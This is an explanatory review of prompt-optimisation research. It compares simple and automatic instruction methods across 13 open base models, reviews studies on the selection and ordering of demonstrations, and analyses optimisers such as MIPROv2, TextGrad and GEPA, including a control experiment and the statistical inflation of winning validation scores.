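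| RLPrompt | 16 per label for training and 16 per label for validation | Label probabilities of the tested model | About 6 million passes for two labels and five tokens |

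## Simple and automatic instructions compared on 13 open models

The studies that introduced SPELL, APE and RLPrompt used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which method works best. Ajith and colleagues ran all seven ways of choosing an instruction under the same conditions. They tested 13 open base models with 1.1 to 20 billion parameters: four each from the BLOOM and OPT families, three from GPT-Neo and two from LLaMA. The nine tasks were of three types:

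- Classification: the topic of a news story (AG News), whether one statement follows from another (ANLI), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) and the emotion in a tweet (Emotion).
- Multiple choice: continuing a short text (HellaSwag) and answering questions about a passage (CosmosQA).
- Open answers: general-knowledge questions with no passage to consult (TriviaQA and NQ-Open).

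The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and averaged the results. They measured accuracy in three settings: without demonstrations, with six random demonstrations, and with six demonstrations when the test inputs contained misspellings and stray capitals. They also used two measures of how much few-shot accuracy varies when the demonstrations or their order change.

The figures below are from the first version of the study, released in 2023. The conference version of June 2024 has the same design and conclusion.

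### Mean relative gain

The models differ greatly in ability, so a change of 2 points means more for some than for others. Ajith and colleagues therefore express each result as a percentage of what the model scores on average. For one model and one task, let aᵢ be the accuracy with method i, and ā the average accuracy over all the methods. Then

relative gain of method i = 100 × (aᵢ − ā) / ā

The mean relative gain is the average of this figure over the models. Here is an example with three instructions and two models, with relative gains in brackets:

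| Instruction | Weak model | Strong model | Plain average | Mean relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% (−16.7) | 60% (0) | 35% | −8.3% |
| B | 12% (0) | 62% (+3.3) | 37% | +1.7% |
| C | 14% (+16.7) | 58% (−3.3) | 36% | +6.7% |

B has the best plain average, but C has the best mean relative gain because its 2-point lead over the average on the weak model counts five times as much as its 2-point deficit on the strong one.

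Ajith and colleagues considered two other ways to combine results. HELM, the Stanford evaluation package, uses the share of head-to-head comparisons that a competitor wins. In the example, B would win three of its four comparisons and C would win two, but the method ignores how large each win is. BIG-Bench, the task collection, rescales scores so that 0 is poor performance and 100 is excellent. Experts must decide what counts as poor and excellent, and here they would have had to do so for every combination of task, metric and model size.

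Mean relative gain compares each method with the average of all of them, so the gains on a task add up to about zero, and one very bad method makes the others look better. On AG News without demonstrations, APE was 15.6% below average and the null instruction was 2.3% above. Excluding APE would have raised the average by about 2.6% and put the null instruction slightly below it.

### Results without demonstrations

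The table shows the best and worst method on each task, with mean relative gains in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot: best | Zero-shot: worst | Few-shot: best | Few-shot: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | PromptSource +5.8 | APE −15.6 | Generic +5.2 | APE −15.4 |
| ANLI | PromptSource +1.4 | APE −3.9 | SPELL +0.3 | Null −0.2 |
| BoolQ | Null +2.5 | RLPrompt −1.9 | Null +0.9 | PromptSource −0.8 |
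| IMDB | PromptSource +4.3 | Null −3.5 | Ad hoc +0.6 | Null −0.8 |
| Emotion | PromptSource +5.1 | Null −5.3 | Null +5.9 | SPELL −6.8 |
| HellaSwag | Null +2.5 | PromptSource −1.5 | RLPrompt +0.3 | SPELL −0.2 |
| CosmosQA | Null +5.9 | PromptSource −3.4 | Null +1.3 | PromptSource −0.9 |
| TriviaQA | PromptSource +17.0 | SPELL −5.9 | Null +0.5 | PromptSource −0.4 |
| NQ-Open | PromptSource +22.2 | Null −25.7 | PromptSource +0.6 | Ad hoc −0.5 |

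Without demonstrations, no automatic method was best on any of the nine tasks. PromptSource's hand-written instructions were best on six and the null instruction on the other three. The margins varied, however, and PromptSource led SPELL by only 0.2% on ANLI and RLPrompt by 0.9% on AG News.

The largest percentages don't necessarily mean the largest differences in accuracy. Small base models usually answer few NQ-Open questions correctly. If the average accuracy there was 5%, PromptSource's 22.2% gain would have raised it to 6.1%, and the null instruction would have scored 3.7%, a difference of 2.4 points. If the average on AG News was 60%, PromptSource would have scored 63.5% and APE 50.6%, a difference of 12.9 points, about five times as large.

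Leaving out the instruction was either the best or the worst choice on six of the nine tasks. It did well on both multiple-choice tasks, where PromptSource was the worst method. The task in HellaSwag is to pick a sensible continuation, which is what a base model's training prepares it for, so an instruction in front of the text may only interfere. For open questions, an instruction can specify the answer's length and form, which the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" don't. This may be why PromptSource helped most on TriviaQA and NQ-Open.

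### Results with six demonstrations

With six demonstrations in the prompt, the null instruction was best on four tasks, a generic instruction on one, and automatic methods on two (SPELL on ANLI and RLPrompt on HellaSwag). Results were similar with misspelled inputs, where the null or generic instruction was best on six tasks.

Many of these wins are tiny. On seven of the nine tasks, the best and worst methods were less than 2.5% apart. On TriviaQA, the null instruction beat the runner-up by 0.34%, which at an accuracy of 40% would be about one question in 700. The tables have no error bars, and margins this small could easily be due to chance. Demonstrations made the choice of instruction almost irrelevant on these tasks. The clearest case is NQ-Open, where the gap between the best and worst methods was 48% without demonstrations and 1% with them.

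The choice still mattered on AG News and Emotion. The table gives the results for those two tasks, together with each method's average over the seven tasks on which all the methods ran:

| Method | AG News, few-shot | Emotion, few-shot | Seven tasks, few-shot | Seven tasks, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | +4.1 | +5.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| Generic | +5.2 | +4.8 | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| RLPrompt | +5.1 | +4.9 | +1.6 | +1.1 |
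| Ad hoc | +2.2 | −5.6 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| PromptSource | +0.8 | −4.4 | −0.7 | +1.6 |
| SPELL | −2.0 | −6.8 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| APE | −15.4 | +1.2 | −2.1 | −3.4 |

The three methods that don't describe the task in readable words ranked highest on both tasks. Ajith and colleagues suggest that when a model fails to interpret an instruction, the instruction adds noise. This would explain why RLPrompt's strings of unrelated tokens did as well as "Solve the following task:". But two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and the readable instructions did little harm on the other seven.

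RLPrompt is also a partial exception to the study's main finding that simple methods usually beat automatic ones. It was above average on five of seven tasks, both with and without demonstrations. Averaged over the seven tasks, it came second to PromptSource in zero-shot prompts and tied with the null instruction, an empty string, in few-shot prompts. That tie is a weak result for a method that needs millions of passes through a model.

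APE's poor few-shot average comes entirely from AG News. On the other eight tasks it was 0.05% above average. The mistaken "U.S." category in one of its instructions may have led the models to leave some American stories out of "World". The six demonstrations did not fix this, since APE was about as far behind on AG News with them as without.

### Smaller and larger models

Seven of the models have fewer than 6 billion parameters and six have more. Ajith and colleagues averaged the gains within each group and task type, then took the difference between the best and worst methods, in per cent:

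| Task type | Zero-shot, smaller | Zero-shot, larger | Few-shot, smaller | Few-shot, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 5.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| Multiple choice | 4.6 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Open answers | 40.9 | 25.9 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

When prompts included demonstrations, the choice of instruction affected the larger models' scores less. The researchers infer that these models were better at working out the task from examples. The change was substantial only in classification, where the range fell from 7.2% to 2.9%. Part of that fall could be arithmetic, because the same difference in points is a smaller percentage of a higher score. But even if average accuracy had risen from 40% to 60%, that alone would have reduced the range only to 4.8%, so the inference is plausible.

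Without demonstrations, the larger models depended more on the instruction in classification and multiple choice. The two LLaMA models, both in the larger group, responded strongly to instructions, but they don't account for most of the difference. With LLaMA removed from the group averages, the larger models' ranges are still about 8.8% and 9.3%, well above those of the smaller models.

On open questions, the range narrowed from 40.9% to 25.9% of average accuracy, but it may have grown in percentage points. For example, if average accuracy rose from 5% to 15%, the range would have grown from about 2 points to almost 4.

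### Differences between model families

The best method often changed from one family to another. These were the winners after averaging over the tasks of each type:

| Family | Setting | Classification | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Zero-shot | Generic +5.0 | Null +3.6 | PromptSource +14.2 |
| GPT-Neo | Zero-shot | Ad hoc +2.2 | Null +1.3 | PromptSource +35.8 |
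| LLaMA | Zero-shot | PromptSource +10.0 | Null +9.3 | APE +12.6 |
| OPT | Zero-shot | PromptSource +2.2 | Null +4.5 | PromptSource +18.7 |
| BLOOM | Few-shot | Generic +3.6 | Null +1.1 | Null +0.9 |
| GPT-Neo | Few-shot | Null +1.3 | Null +0.3 | APE +0.9 |
| LLaMA | Few-shot | Null +1.4 | RLPrompt +0.8 | Ad hoc +0.3 |
| OPT | Few-shot | RLPrompt +2.5 | Null +0.7 | Generic +0.6 |

On zero-shot multiple choice, all four model families did best with no instruction, one of the study's most consistent results. PromptSource's lead in zero-shot classification is less general, because almost half of it comes from the two LLaMA models. The average gain was 3.2% across all 13 models, but about 2% without those two.

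The pooled zero-shot results, in which the automatic methods won none of the nine tasks, understate how well those methods did. When each task is counted separately for each model family, they won 11 of 36 comparisons, including four of nine on LLaMA. That is still somewhat worse than chance, since they would have won about 15 if all the methods had been equally good.

Pooling the model families hides these wins because a method that suits one family may not suit another. In zero-shot classification, RLPrompt was 3.8% above average on BLOOM and 5.6% below on LLaMA. On open questions, APE was 8.4% below average on BLOOM and 12.6% above on LLaMA. The family results are noisier than the pooled ones, especially for LLaMA, where each figure averages only two models.

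### The choice and order of demonstrations

Few-shot prompts also depend on which demonstrations the evaluator includes and how they are ordered. Ajith and colleagues measured both effects as standard deviations of accuracy. With the null instruction they were, in points:

| Task | Different demonstrations | Different order |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| ANLI | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 4.7 | 3.8 |
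| IMDB | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Emotion | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| HellaSwag | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| CosmosQA | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| NQ-Open | 2.3 | 1.3 |

No method of choosing the instruction made few-shot scores much steadier. For a given task, the seven methods' standard deviations differed by at most 0.8 points when the demonstrations changed and by at most 1.4 points when their order changed.

With a standard deviation of 8.1 points on CosmosQA, the best and worst of ten random sets of demonstrations would typically be about 25 points apart. The best and worst ways of choosing an instruction differed by only 2.3% in few-shot prompts, or about 1 point at an accuracy of 50%. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of instructions, because the 2.3% is an average over 13 models, in which gains on one model cancel losses on another, while the standard deviations describe variation within single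 models. The 8-point gap that Habba and colleagues found between instruction wordings for Mistral-7B suggests that instructions can matter a good deal for one model. Even so, if an evaluator compares instructions using one random set of demonstrations, the scores may depend more on the demonstrations than on the instructions.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, separated the two effects more carefully on 15 newer models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters plus GPT-5 nano. For each task they drew ten sets of demonstrations and ran every set in ten orders, which gives a ten-by-ten grid of accuracies. Let a(i, j) be the accuracy with set i in order j. Then

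order sensitivity = average over i of the standard deviation of a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)

selection sensitivity = average over j of the standard deviation of a(1, j), …, a(10, j)

They sorted each set alphabetically (and by label, in classification) and then applied the same rearrangement to all of them, so that "the same order" would be meaningful for different sets.

Changing the order of the demonstrations moved accuracy by 1.97 points on average, and choosing different ones moved it by 2.25. Order mattered almost as much as selection in classification, but clearly less in mathematics. Some of this variation is noise, because with 500 test questions, accuracy near 60% and a correlation of 0.8 between prompts, the scores of equally good prompts would still have a standard deviation of about 1 point. Qwen2.5-7B, with an order sensitivity of 1.2 points, was therefore barely affected by order.

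Larger models were generally less sensitive to order, with two exceptions on DBpedia, a 14-way topic classification task. GPT-5 nano had an order sensitivity of 6.1 points, and Llama-3.1-8B had one of 8.8. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy averaged only 32.6% over random orders, compared with 63.9% for a 1B model from the same series. Li and colleagues raised the 8B model's accuracy to 63.7% by using the best order they found on separate examples.

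Both studies used AG News, where the standard deviations were 6 to 7 points for Ajith's models and under 3 for Li's. The newer models may be better at using examples, but the number of demonstrations probably matters too. AG News has four equally common labels, and six random demonstrations will leave out at least one label 62% of the time. Li and colleagues used eight, which makes a missing label less likely.

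Searching over orders can raise accuracy. Li and colleagues tried 128 orders on a validation set and kept the best. This raised average test accuracy over 12 models from 51.1% to 55.8% on sorting newspaper articles by topic. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the average over 11 models rose by 1.7 points. About 250 validation examples were enough to choose a good order. However, the best order for one task did not help on other tasks. Orders chosen on GSM8K gave 14.5% on the harder problems of MATH, no better than the 14.8% average for random orders.

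More demonstrations don't always reduce the problem. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) put each set of demonstrations in five random orders and measured the standard deviation of accuracy. In classification tasks, the standard deviation stayed low with many demonstrations. In reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes worked steps, it grew with the number of demonstrations.

The position of the whole block of demonstrations also matters. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) finds that accuracy is usually higher when the same demonstrations come at the beginning of the prompt than near the end. The effect is smaller in large models but doesn't disappear. Ajith's results cover only one placement, between the instruction and the test question.

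An evaluator with a limited budget may thus gain more by searching for demonstrations than for instructions. In *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared the two on hard reasoning tasks with Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini models, and checked the main findings on GPT-3.5. They held back 20% of each task's examples for validation. When the model answered one of these correctly, the question and the model's written working became a possible demonstration, so nobody had to write demonstrations by hand. One of their searches tried random combinations of them and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy.

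Demonstrations from this random search, used with the plain instruction "Let's think step by step", beat the best optimised instructions used with random demonstrations. Optimising both the instructions and the demonstrations worked better still. Some optimised instructions also contained examples, which seemed to contribute more than the rest of the text.

### Limits of the comparison

On their conference poster, Ajith and colleagues advise practitioners to use curated instructions in zero-shot prompts, leave the instruction out of few-shot prompts, and use few-shot prompts whenever possible. The first recommendation fits their results for classification and open questions but not for multiple choice, where PromptSource was the worst method on both tasks. The second is a reasonable default for these models, since adding an instruction to demonstrations rarely helped much and sometimes hurt.

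The third doesn't follow from the mean relative gains, because each gain is relative to its own setting's average. A gain of 5% without demonstrations and one of 1% with them can't show which setting produced more correct answers. The researchers argue that few-shot accuracy depends less on the instruction, but it also depends on the demonstrations, and on several of these tasks it did so heavily. Demonstrations may still have raised accuracy a good deal, as they often do for base models.

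Demonstrations may also help reasoning models less. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) measures how well models rank texts by difficulty. Adding one demonstration per difficulty level raised the correlation with the true levels by 0.080 when the models scored texts directly, but by only 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning first.

All 13 of Ajith's models are base models from 2023 or earlier, so an instruction could help only by making the right answer a more natural continuation of the text. An instruction-tuned model should make better use of an instruction's content. That could favour carefully optimised instructions or make a plain one sufficient.

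The comparison also put the automatic methods at a disadvantage. APE's instructions were chosen without using any of the 13 tested models. RLPrompt ran with its default settings, and Ajith and colleagues acknowledge on the poster that automatic methods may need extensive tuning. SPELL selected instructions separately for each tested model, yet it was below average in both settings. Matching the instruction to the model is therefore not enough by itself to produce good results, at least when the selection uses perplexity and no correct answers.

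RLPrompt was also missing from the two open-answer tasks. Ajith and colleagues considered it not directly applicable to generated text, although Deng and colleagues had already used it to rewrite sentences. Ajith and colleagues could have used a reward for matching the reference answer, but that would have required code changes and a lot of computation. PromptSource had its largest percentage gains on these two tasks, where it led five methods instead of six.

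The study apparently did not try a search that scores instructions on labelled examples using the model being tested, as Zhou and colleagues had done with APE. Wan and colleagues did score candidates with the tested model, and in their zero-shot results APE and newer optimisers clearly improved on "Let's think step by step". Their models were also larger and instruction-tuned, and their tasks were harder, so the better match between search and test is only one possible reason the results differ.

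## Newer optimisers and what their added steps contribute

APE writes all its candidate instructions before testing any of them, and uses the test results only to choose the best one. Of three optimisers published since 2024, MIPROv2 searches for combinations of instructions and demonstrations that work well together, while TextGrad and GEPA use a language model to analyse the tested model's mistakes and rewrite the prompt. A larger gain than APE's doesn't prove that these extra steps work, because an optimiser that also tries more prompts has more chances to find a good one.

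All three can optimise systems that call a language model several times. A question-answering system might use one call to write a search query, another to summarise the results, and another to answer. Each call, or module, has its own prompt, but often only the final answer has a score, so the optimiser has to work out which prompt caused a failure.

### MIPROv2: searching over combinations

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, introduced the first version, MIPRO. MIPROv2 is its successor in DSPy, a software library for building systems of this kind. The method has three stages:

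1. It runs the whole system on training examples. When the final output scores well enough, it saves each module's input and output as a possible demonstration for that module.
2. A language model writes several instructions for each module. It can see a summary of the dataset, a description of the system, some of the saved demonstrations and earlier instructions with their scores.
3. A search program looks for the best combination of instructions and demonstrations.

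The third stage is necessary because the number of combinations grows quickly. When Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested MIPROv2 in *GEPA*, they had it propose 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations. One module then has 18 × 18 = 324 combinations, and a system with two modules has about 105,000. MIPRO therefore runs each combination it tries on only a small random batch of examples. It uses the scores to estimate which choices tend to go with good results, and picks those more often in later trials. At intervals it takes the combination with the highest average score so far and runs it on the full training set. At the end it returns the best of the fully tested combinations.

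With Llama 3 8B, MIPRO beat the other optimisers in the study on five of seven tasks, by as much as 13% in accuracy. Demonstrations were often essential for the largest gains, as Wan and colleagues also found, but instructions mattered more on tasks with conditional rules. The search can only combine what the second stage has written, so it cannot add an important rule that all 18 instructions omit.

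### TextGrad: criticism in place of a score

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, took their design from the way developers train neural networks. Training computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the error. TextGrad uses written criticism instead, so "gradient" is a metaphor here. Let M stand for a call to a language model. One update takes three calls after the system has answered and an evaluator has commented on the answer:

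- criticism of the answer = M(answer, evaluation)
- criticism of the prompt = M(prompt, answer, criticism of the answer)
- new prompt = M(prompt, criticism of the prompt)

Suppose the prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the model labels "I laughed all through the funeral scene" as positive. The first call might return the criticism that the scene was probably not meant to be funny. The second might return a suggestion that the prompt mention unintended reactions, and the third would add a sentence about them. TextGrad usually collects criticism from several examples before it rewrites the prompt, so that the wording doesn't depend on one odd review.

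In one example, TextGrad raised accuracy on a counting task from 77.8% to 91.9%. The starting prompt told the model to think step by step, and the final one told it to list each item with its quantity and then add up the quantities. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 51% to 55%, but in that test TextGrad revised the answers to individual questions, so the gain isn't evidence about prompts.

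### GEPA: several lines of revision

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also has a model rewrite prompts after reading about failures. It starts with a pool that contains only the original prompts and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool and one of its modules.
2. Run the system on three training examples, recording the module's inputs, outputs and reasoning together with written feedback from the scoring program.
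3. Have a language model read this record and rewrite the module's prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same three examples. If it scores higher than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on the whole validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the validation set. Comparing a rewrite with the original on three examples is a weak filter. If each answer is right or wrong, accuracy is 50% and the runs are independent, a rewrite that is no better than the original will score higher about a third of the time. Most of the selection happens on the validation set, which also uses most of the budget.

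The written feedback can contain much more information than a score. On HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several Wikipedia articles, the feedback lists the relevant articles that the system has not yet found. The rewriting model has a standing instruction to copy "niche and domain specific factual information" into the prompt.

GEPA doesn't always revise the candidate with the best average. For each validation question, it finds the candidates with the highest score. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every question and better on at least one. It draws from the rest at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which each is best. Here is an example with four questions:

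| Candidate | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 3/4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1/4 |

C has the lowest average, but it is the only candidate that answers question 4, so its prompt may contain something that A's lacks. A greedy search would always revise A.

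An optional step, Merge, takes two candidates that have improved different modules and combines those modules in a new one.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. Besides HotpotQA, these were IFBench (obeying precise rules about the output), HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim), PUPA (using an untrusted model without leaking personal information), and two sets of mathematics problems, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math. They compared it with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO ran each training question 12 times and made the better responses more probable. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the test scores in per cent were:

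| Task | Unoptimised | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 |

GEPA scored 5.9 points higher than GRPO on average and 19 points higher on HotpotQA. GRPO scored 6 points higher on AIME-2025, a difference of only 9 in 150 answers (30 questions, each answered five times). GRPO trained a small set of added weights in these runs, but GEPA's lead was similar when Agrawal and colleagues used GRPO to train all the weights on a version of HoVer.

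The study's best-known figure is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, where a rollout is one run of the system on one example. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its final prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GEPA's full search on IFBench took 3,593 rollouts, because a better prompt could still have turned up after rollout 678. Across all six tasks, GEPA's budget averaged 3,936 rollouts, about a sixth of GRPO's. GEPA also gained least on IFBench, 1.7 points on 294 test items, which could be chance.

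GEPA led MIPROv2 by 7.0 points on average with Qwen3-8B. With GPT-4.1-mini, the unoptimised prompts averaged 53.0%, MIPROv2 58.7%, TextGrad 59.1% and GEPA 65.2%, a lead of 6.6 points over MIPROv2. Agrawal and colleagues (2026) put the lead at over 10 percentage points in the abstract of the conference version, but it is that large only on particular tasks. Their example is a 12-point lead on AIME-2025, where Qwen3-8B scored lower with MIPROv2 than with no optimisation.

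GEPA and MIPROv2 had nearly equal budgets, but GEPA received written feedback while MIPROv2 worked mainly from scores. Nearly two thirds of GEPA's average gain with Qwen3-8B came from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the feedback named the missing articles. Written feedback alone doesn't explain GEPA's lead, because TextGrad also received it, though not separately for each module, and its average was barely above MIPROv2's.

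Unlike APE's instructions, GEPA's prompts transferred well between models. Prompts optimised with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score to 62.0%, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad achieved by optimising for GPT-4.1-mini directly. GEPA's prompts explain the task at length, which probably helps any model that follows instructions well.

### A control that only writes and selects

Every optimiser in this section tries many prompts and keeps one that scored well. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) measured how well this works on its own. Its control, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), is close to APE. In each round, a language model writes a prompt from a few random solved examples, and the program keeps the prompt if its validation score is among the best so far. The model gets no feedback on scores or mistakes and never revises an earlier prompt.

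Chen first applied the control to StablePrompt, an optimiser from 2024 that trains a language model to write better prompts. He froze the writing model and left the rest of the procedure unchanged, which isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Gemma 1.1 7B both wrote the prompts and did the tasks. The table gives average scores in per cent, the difference in points with its 95% confidence interval, and the cost of a run:

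| Tasks | With training | Without | Difference | Cost with | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE and SuperGLUE (classification) | 76.7 | 77.1 | −0.4 (−2.3 to +2.0) | $5.96 | $1.93 |
| BIG-Bench, classification | 57.6 | 57.2 | +0.4 (−0.7 to +1.6) | $4.76 | $1.35 |
| BIG-Bench, text generation | 63.0 | 60.7 | +2.3 (+0.2 to +4.4) | $2.76 | $1.06 |
| 24 short language tasks | 48.7 | 44.3 | +4.4 (+0.2 to +8.7) | $9.98 | $1.10 |
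| MMLU | 55.9 | 54.1 | +1.8 (+1.0 to +2.7) | $9.57 | $2.63 |

Training the model that writes the prompts made no measurable difference in classification and helped somewhat on other tasks. On the 24 short tasks, the untrained control caught up when Chen ran it for 100 passes through the data instead of 30. It then scored 48.6% and still cost less than the trained version, at $5.90, but it took 14.7 hours instead of 6.7. Most of the saving comes from cheaper hardware. In classification, the control took slightly longer than StablePrompt but could run on a graphics card that costs about $0.40 an hour instead of $1.50.

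These scores are too high in absolute terms because Chen followed StablePrompt's practice of taking the five prompts with the best training scores and reporting whichever did best on the test set. He averaged the results over three random seeds. He argues that the comparison is still fair because he treated both versions the same way, but this method may favour the frozen writing model. Choosing the best of five raises the score more when the prompts differ more, and a frozen model may well produce more varied prompts than one that training has pushed towards a successful style.

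In the second experiment, Chen compared the control with GEPA and MIPROv2 on Agrawal's six tasks, running all the methods himself. These were the scores with GPT-4.1-mini, in per cent:

| Task | Unoptimised | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Control | GEPA's rollouts | Control's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 36.10 | 55.00 | 65.00 | 59.00 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| IFBench | 48.13 | 51.19 | 49.83 | 51.53 | 3,593 | 620 |
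| HoVer | 40.33 | 47.33 | 49.67 | 54.67 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| PUPA | 80.81 | 83.59 | 90.10 | 94.09 | 2,426 | 920 |
| AIME-2025 | 40.00 | 46.67 | 48.00 | 48.00 | 1,839 | 320 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.80 | 57.30 | 64.21 | 59.52 | 1,839 | 620 |
| Average | 50.20 | 56.85 | 61.14 | 61.14 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The control tied with GEPA at 61.14%, using 55% fewer rollouts and costing 32% less. It trailed GEPA by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math but made up the difference on HoVer, PUPA and IFBench. With Qwen3-8B, the control scored slightly lower than GEPA, at 62.05% against 62.46%.

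The control's average also depends on its larger budget on HoVer. Chen first ran the control on that task with 620 rollouts, which gave 45.67%, and then reported a run with as many rollouts as GEPA had. With the short run, the control's average would have been 59.6%. On the other five tasks, the control averaged exactly 1 point less than GEPA while using 79% fewer rollouts. On HoVer, with equal budgets, it scored 5 points higher. A longer search also helped on HotpotQA, where 6,120 rollouts raised the control's score to 63.67%, but Chen left that run out of the main table. Including it would have put the control slightly ahead overall, at 61.9%. With Qwen3-8B, the longer search on HotpotQA did not improve the score.

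The control looks better than GEPA on another of Chen's measures, relative error reduction. If B is the unoptimised score and M the optimised one, this is

(M − B) / (100 − B)

or the share of the remaining errors that optimisation removes. The control averages 26.2% and GEPA 24.2%. The difference comes entirely from PUPA, where the unoptimised score is already 81% and each further point therefore counts for more. Without PUPA, GEPA leads by 19.3% to 17.6%.

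Each of these results comes from a single run, and where Chen had several runs of the control, he showed the one with the best validation score. If the test sets are the same size as Agrawal's and two prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the 6-point gap on HotpotQA is about two standard errors and the gap on LiveBench-Math about one. Results would also vary between optimisation runs. But GEPA led on both tasks with Qwen3-8B too, so chance is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Chen suggests that feedback from each step helps GEPA find where a chain of searches went wrong, though his comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effects of GEPA's other features.

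The set-up also affects scores. Without optimisation, Qwen3-8B scored 27.3% on AIME-2025 in Agrawal's experiments and 47.3% in Chen's, a larger difference than any optimiser made on that task. The control's scores should therefore be compared with Chen's own run of GEPA, not with the higher averages that Agrawal and colleagues published for GPT-4.1-mini.

### One line of revisions or several

Agrawal and colleagues credit much of GEPA's success to the way it chooses which candidate prompt to revise. They tested this on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, changing only how the candidate was chosen. The unoptimised prompts averaged 48.8%. Always revising the best candidate gave 54.9%, choosing among the best four gave 54.0%, and GEPA's own rule gave 61.3%. By this measure, the rule accounts for about half of GEPA's total gain.

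Later work finds less benefit from the rule. *GEPA-Curator* (2026) drops it and keeps a single line of revisions, because an ablation had shown that the rule made little difference. *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) also uses a single line, in which a "teacher" model repeatedly revises the prompt using feedback from the rollouts. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. In interactive games the two methods performed roughly equally, and GRPO did better than prompt optimisation on some games.

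Chang and Chen conclude that a teacher's reasoning can partly replace an elaborate search, which would also explain why the results differ. In Agrawal's test, the small Qwen3-8B rewrote its own prompts. A weak model can easily spoil a good prompt or get stuck, so it helps to keep alternatives to return to. *GEPA-Curator* used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 5, which probably need those alternatives less often. Naive Prompt Optimization is also consistent with Chen's results, because his control removes feedback and revision, while Chang and Chen remove only the competing candidates.

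Part of GEPA's advantage may come from a one-line instruction that its rewriting model should copy facts from the feedback on wrong answers. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) compares GEPA with a simpler optimiser on 12 categories from Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions. The category names appeared only in the feedback. GEPA scored 66.4% and the simpler optimiser 37.2%. The difference can be traced in the search logs to that instruction, which led GEPA's rewriting model to put the names in the prompt. The simpler optimiser's early revisions changed only the formatting and scored zero.

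Copying facts can also make a prompt too specific. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) used GEPA, with GPT-5.5 as the rewriting model, to improve an agent that carries out tasks in a computer terminal. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first set of tasks and to 195 after the second, mostly through lessons about individual tasks. The lessons from the first set seem to have worsened results on other tasks. Chen saw something similar on PUPA, where GEPA's prompts came to 1,180 tokens and included exceptions for particular training cases. The control's prompts came to 270 tokens, stated a general rule for removing personal information, and scored 4 points higher. The category names in Banking77, by contrast, were useful because every test question needed them.

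### Why the winning score is too high

If errors are independent, the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will score, on average, about 3 points above its true accuracy when each is tested on 500 questions. This overestimate is much larger on small validation sets, and Chen's control used only 15 to 50 questions. With 20 questions and a true accuracy of 70%, each score has a standard error of 10.2 points, and the highest of the ten scores will average 85%. An evaluator would see a gain of about 15 points even though the prompts are equally good.

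If the prompts answer the same questions and the errors of any two have correlation r, the expected best score of K equally good prompts on n questions is approximately

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(1 − r)

where p is the true accuracy and c the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, 1.54 for ten prompts and 1.87 for twenty. In the example, the best score falls from 86% to 81% if r is 0.5 and to 77% if r is 0.8. If all ten prompts gave the same answers, r would be 1 and choosing among them would add nothing.

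However, shared questions don't make the scores more accurate. If the 20 questions happen to be easy, all ten prompts will score too high. With r at 0.8, this common error has a standard deviation of about 9 points. It doesn't affect which prompt wins, but it still makes the validation score differ from the test score.

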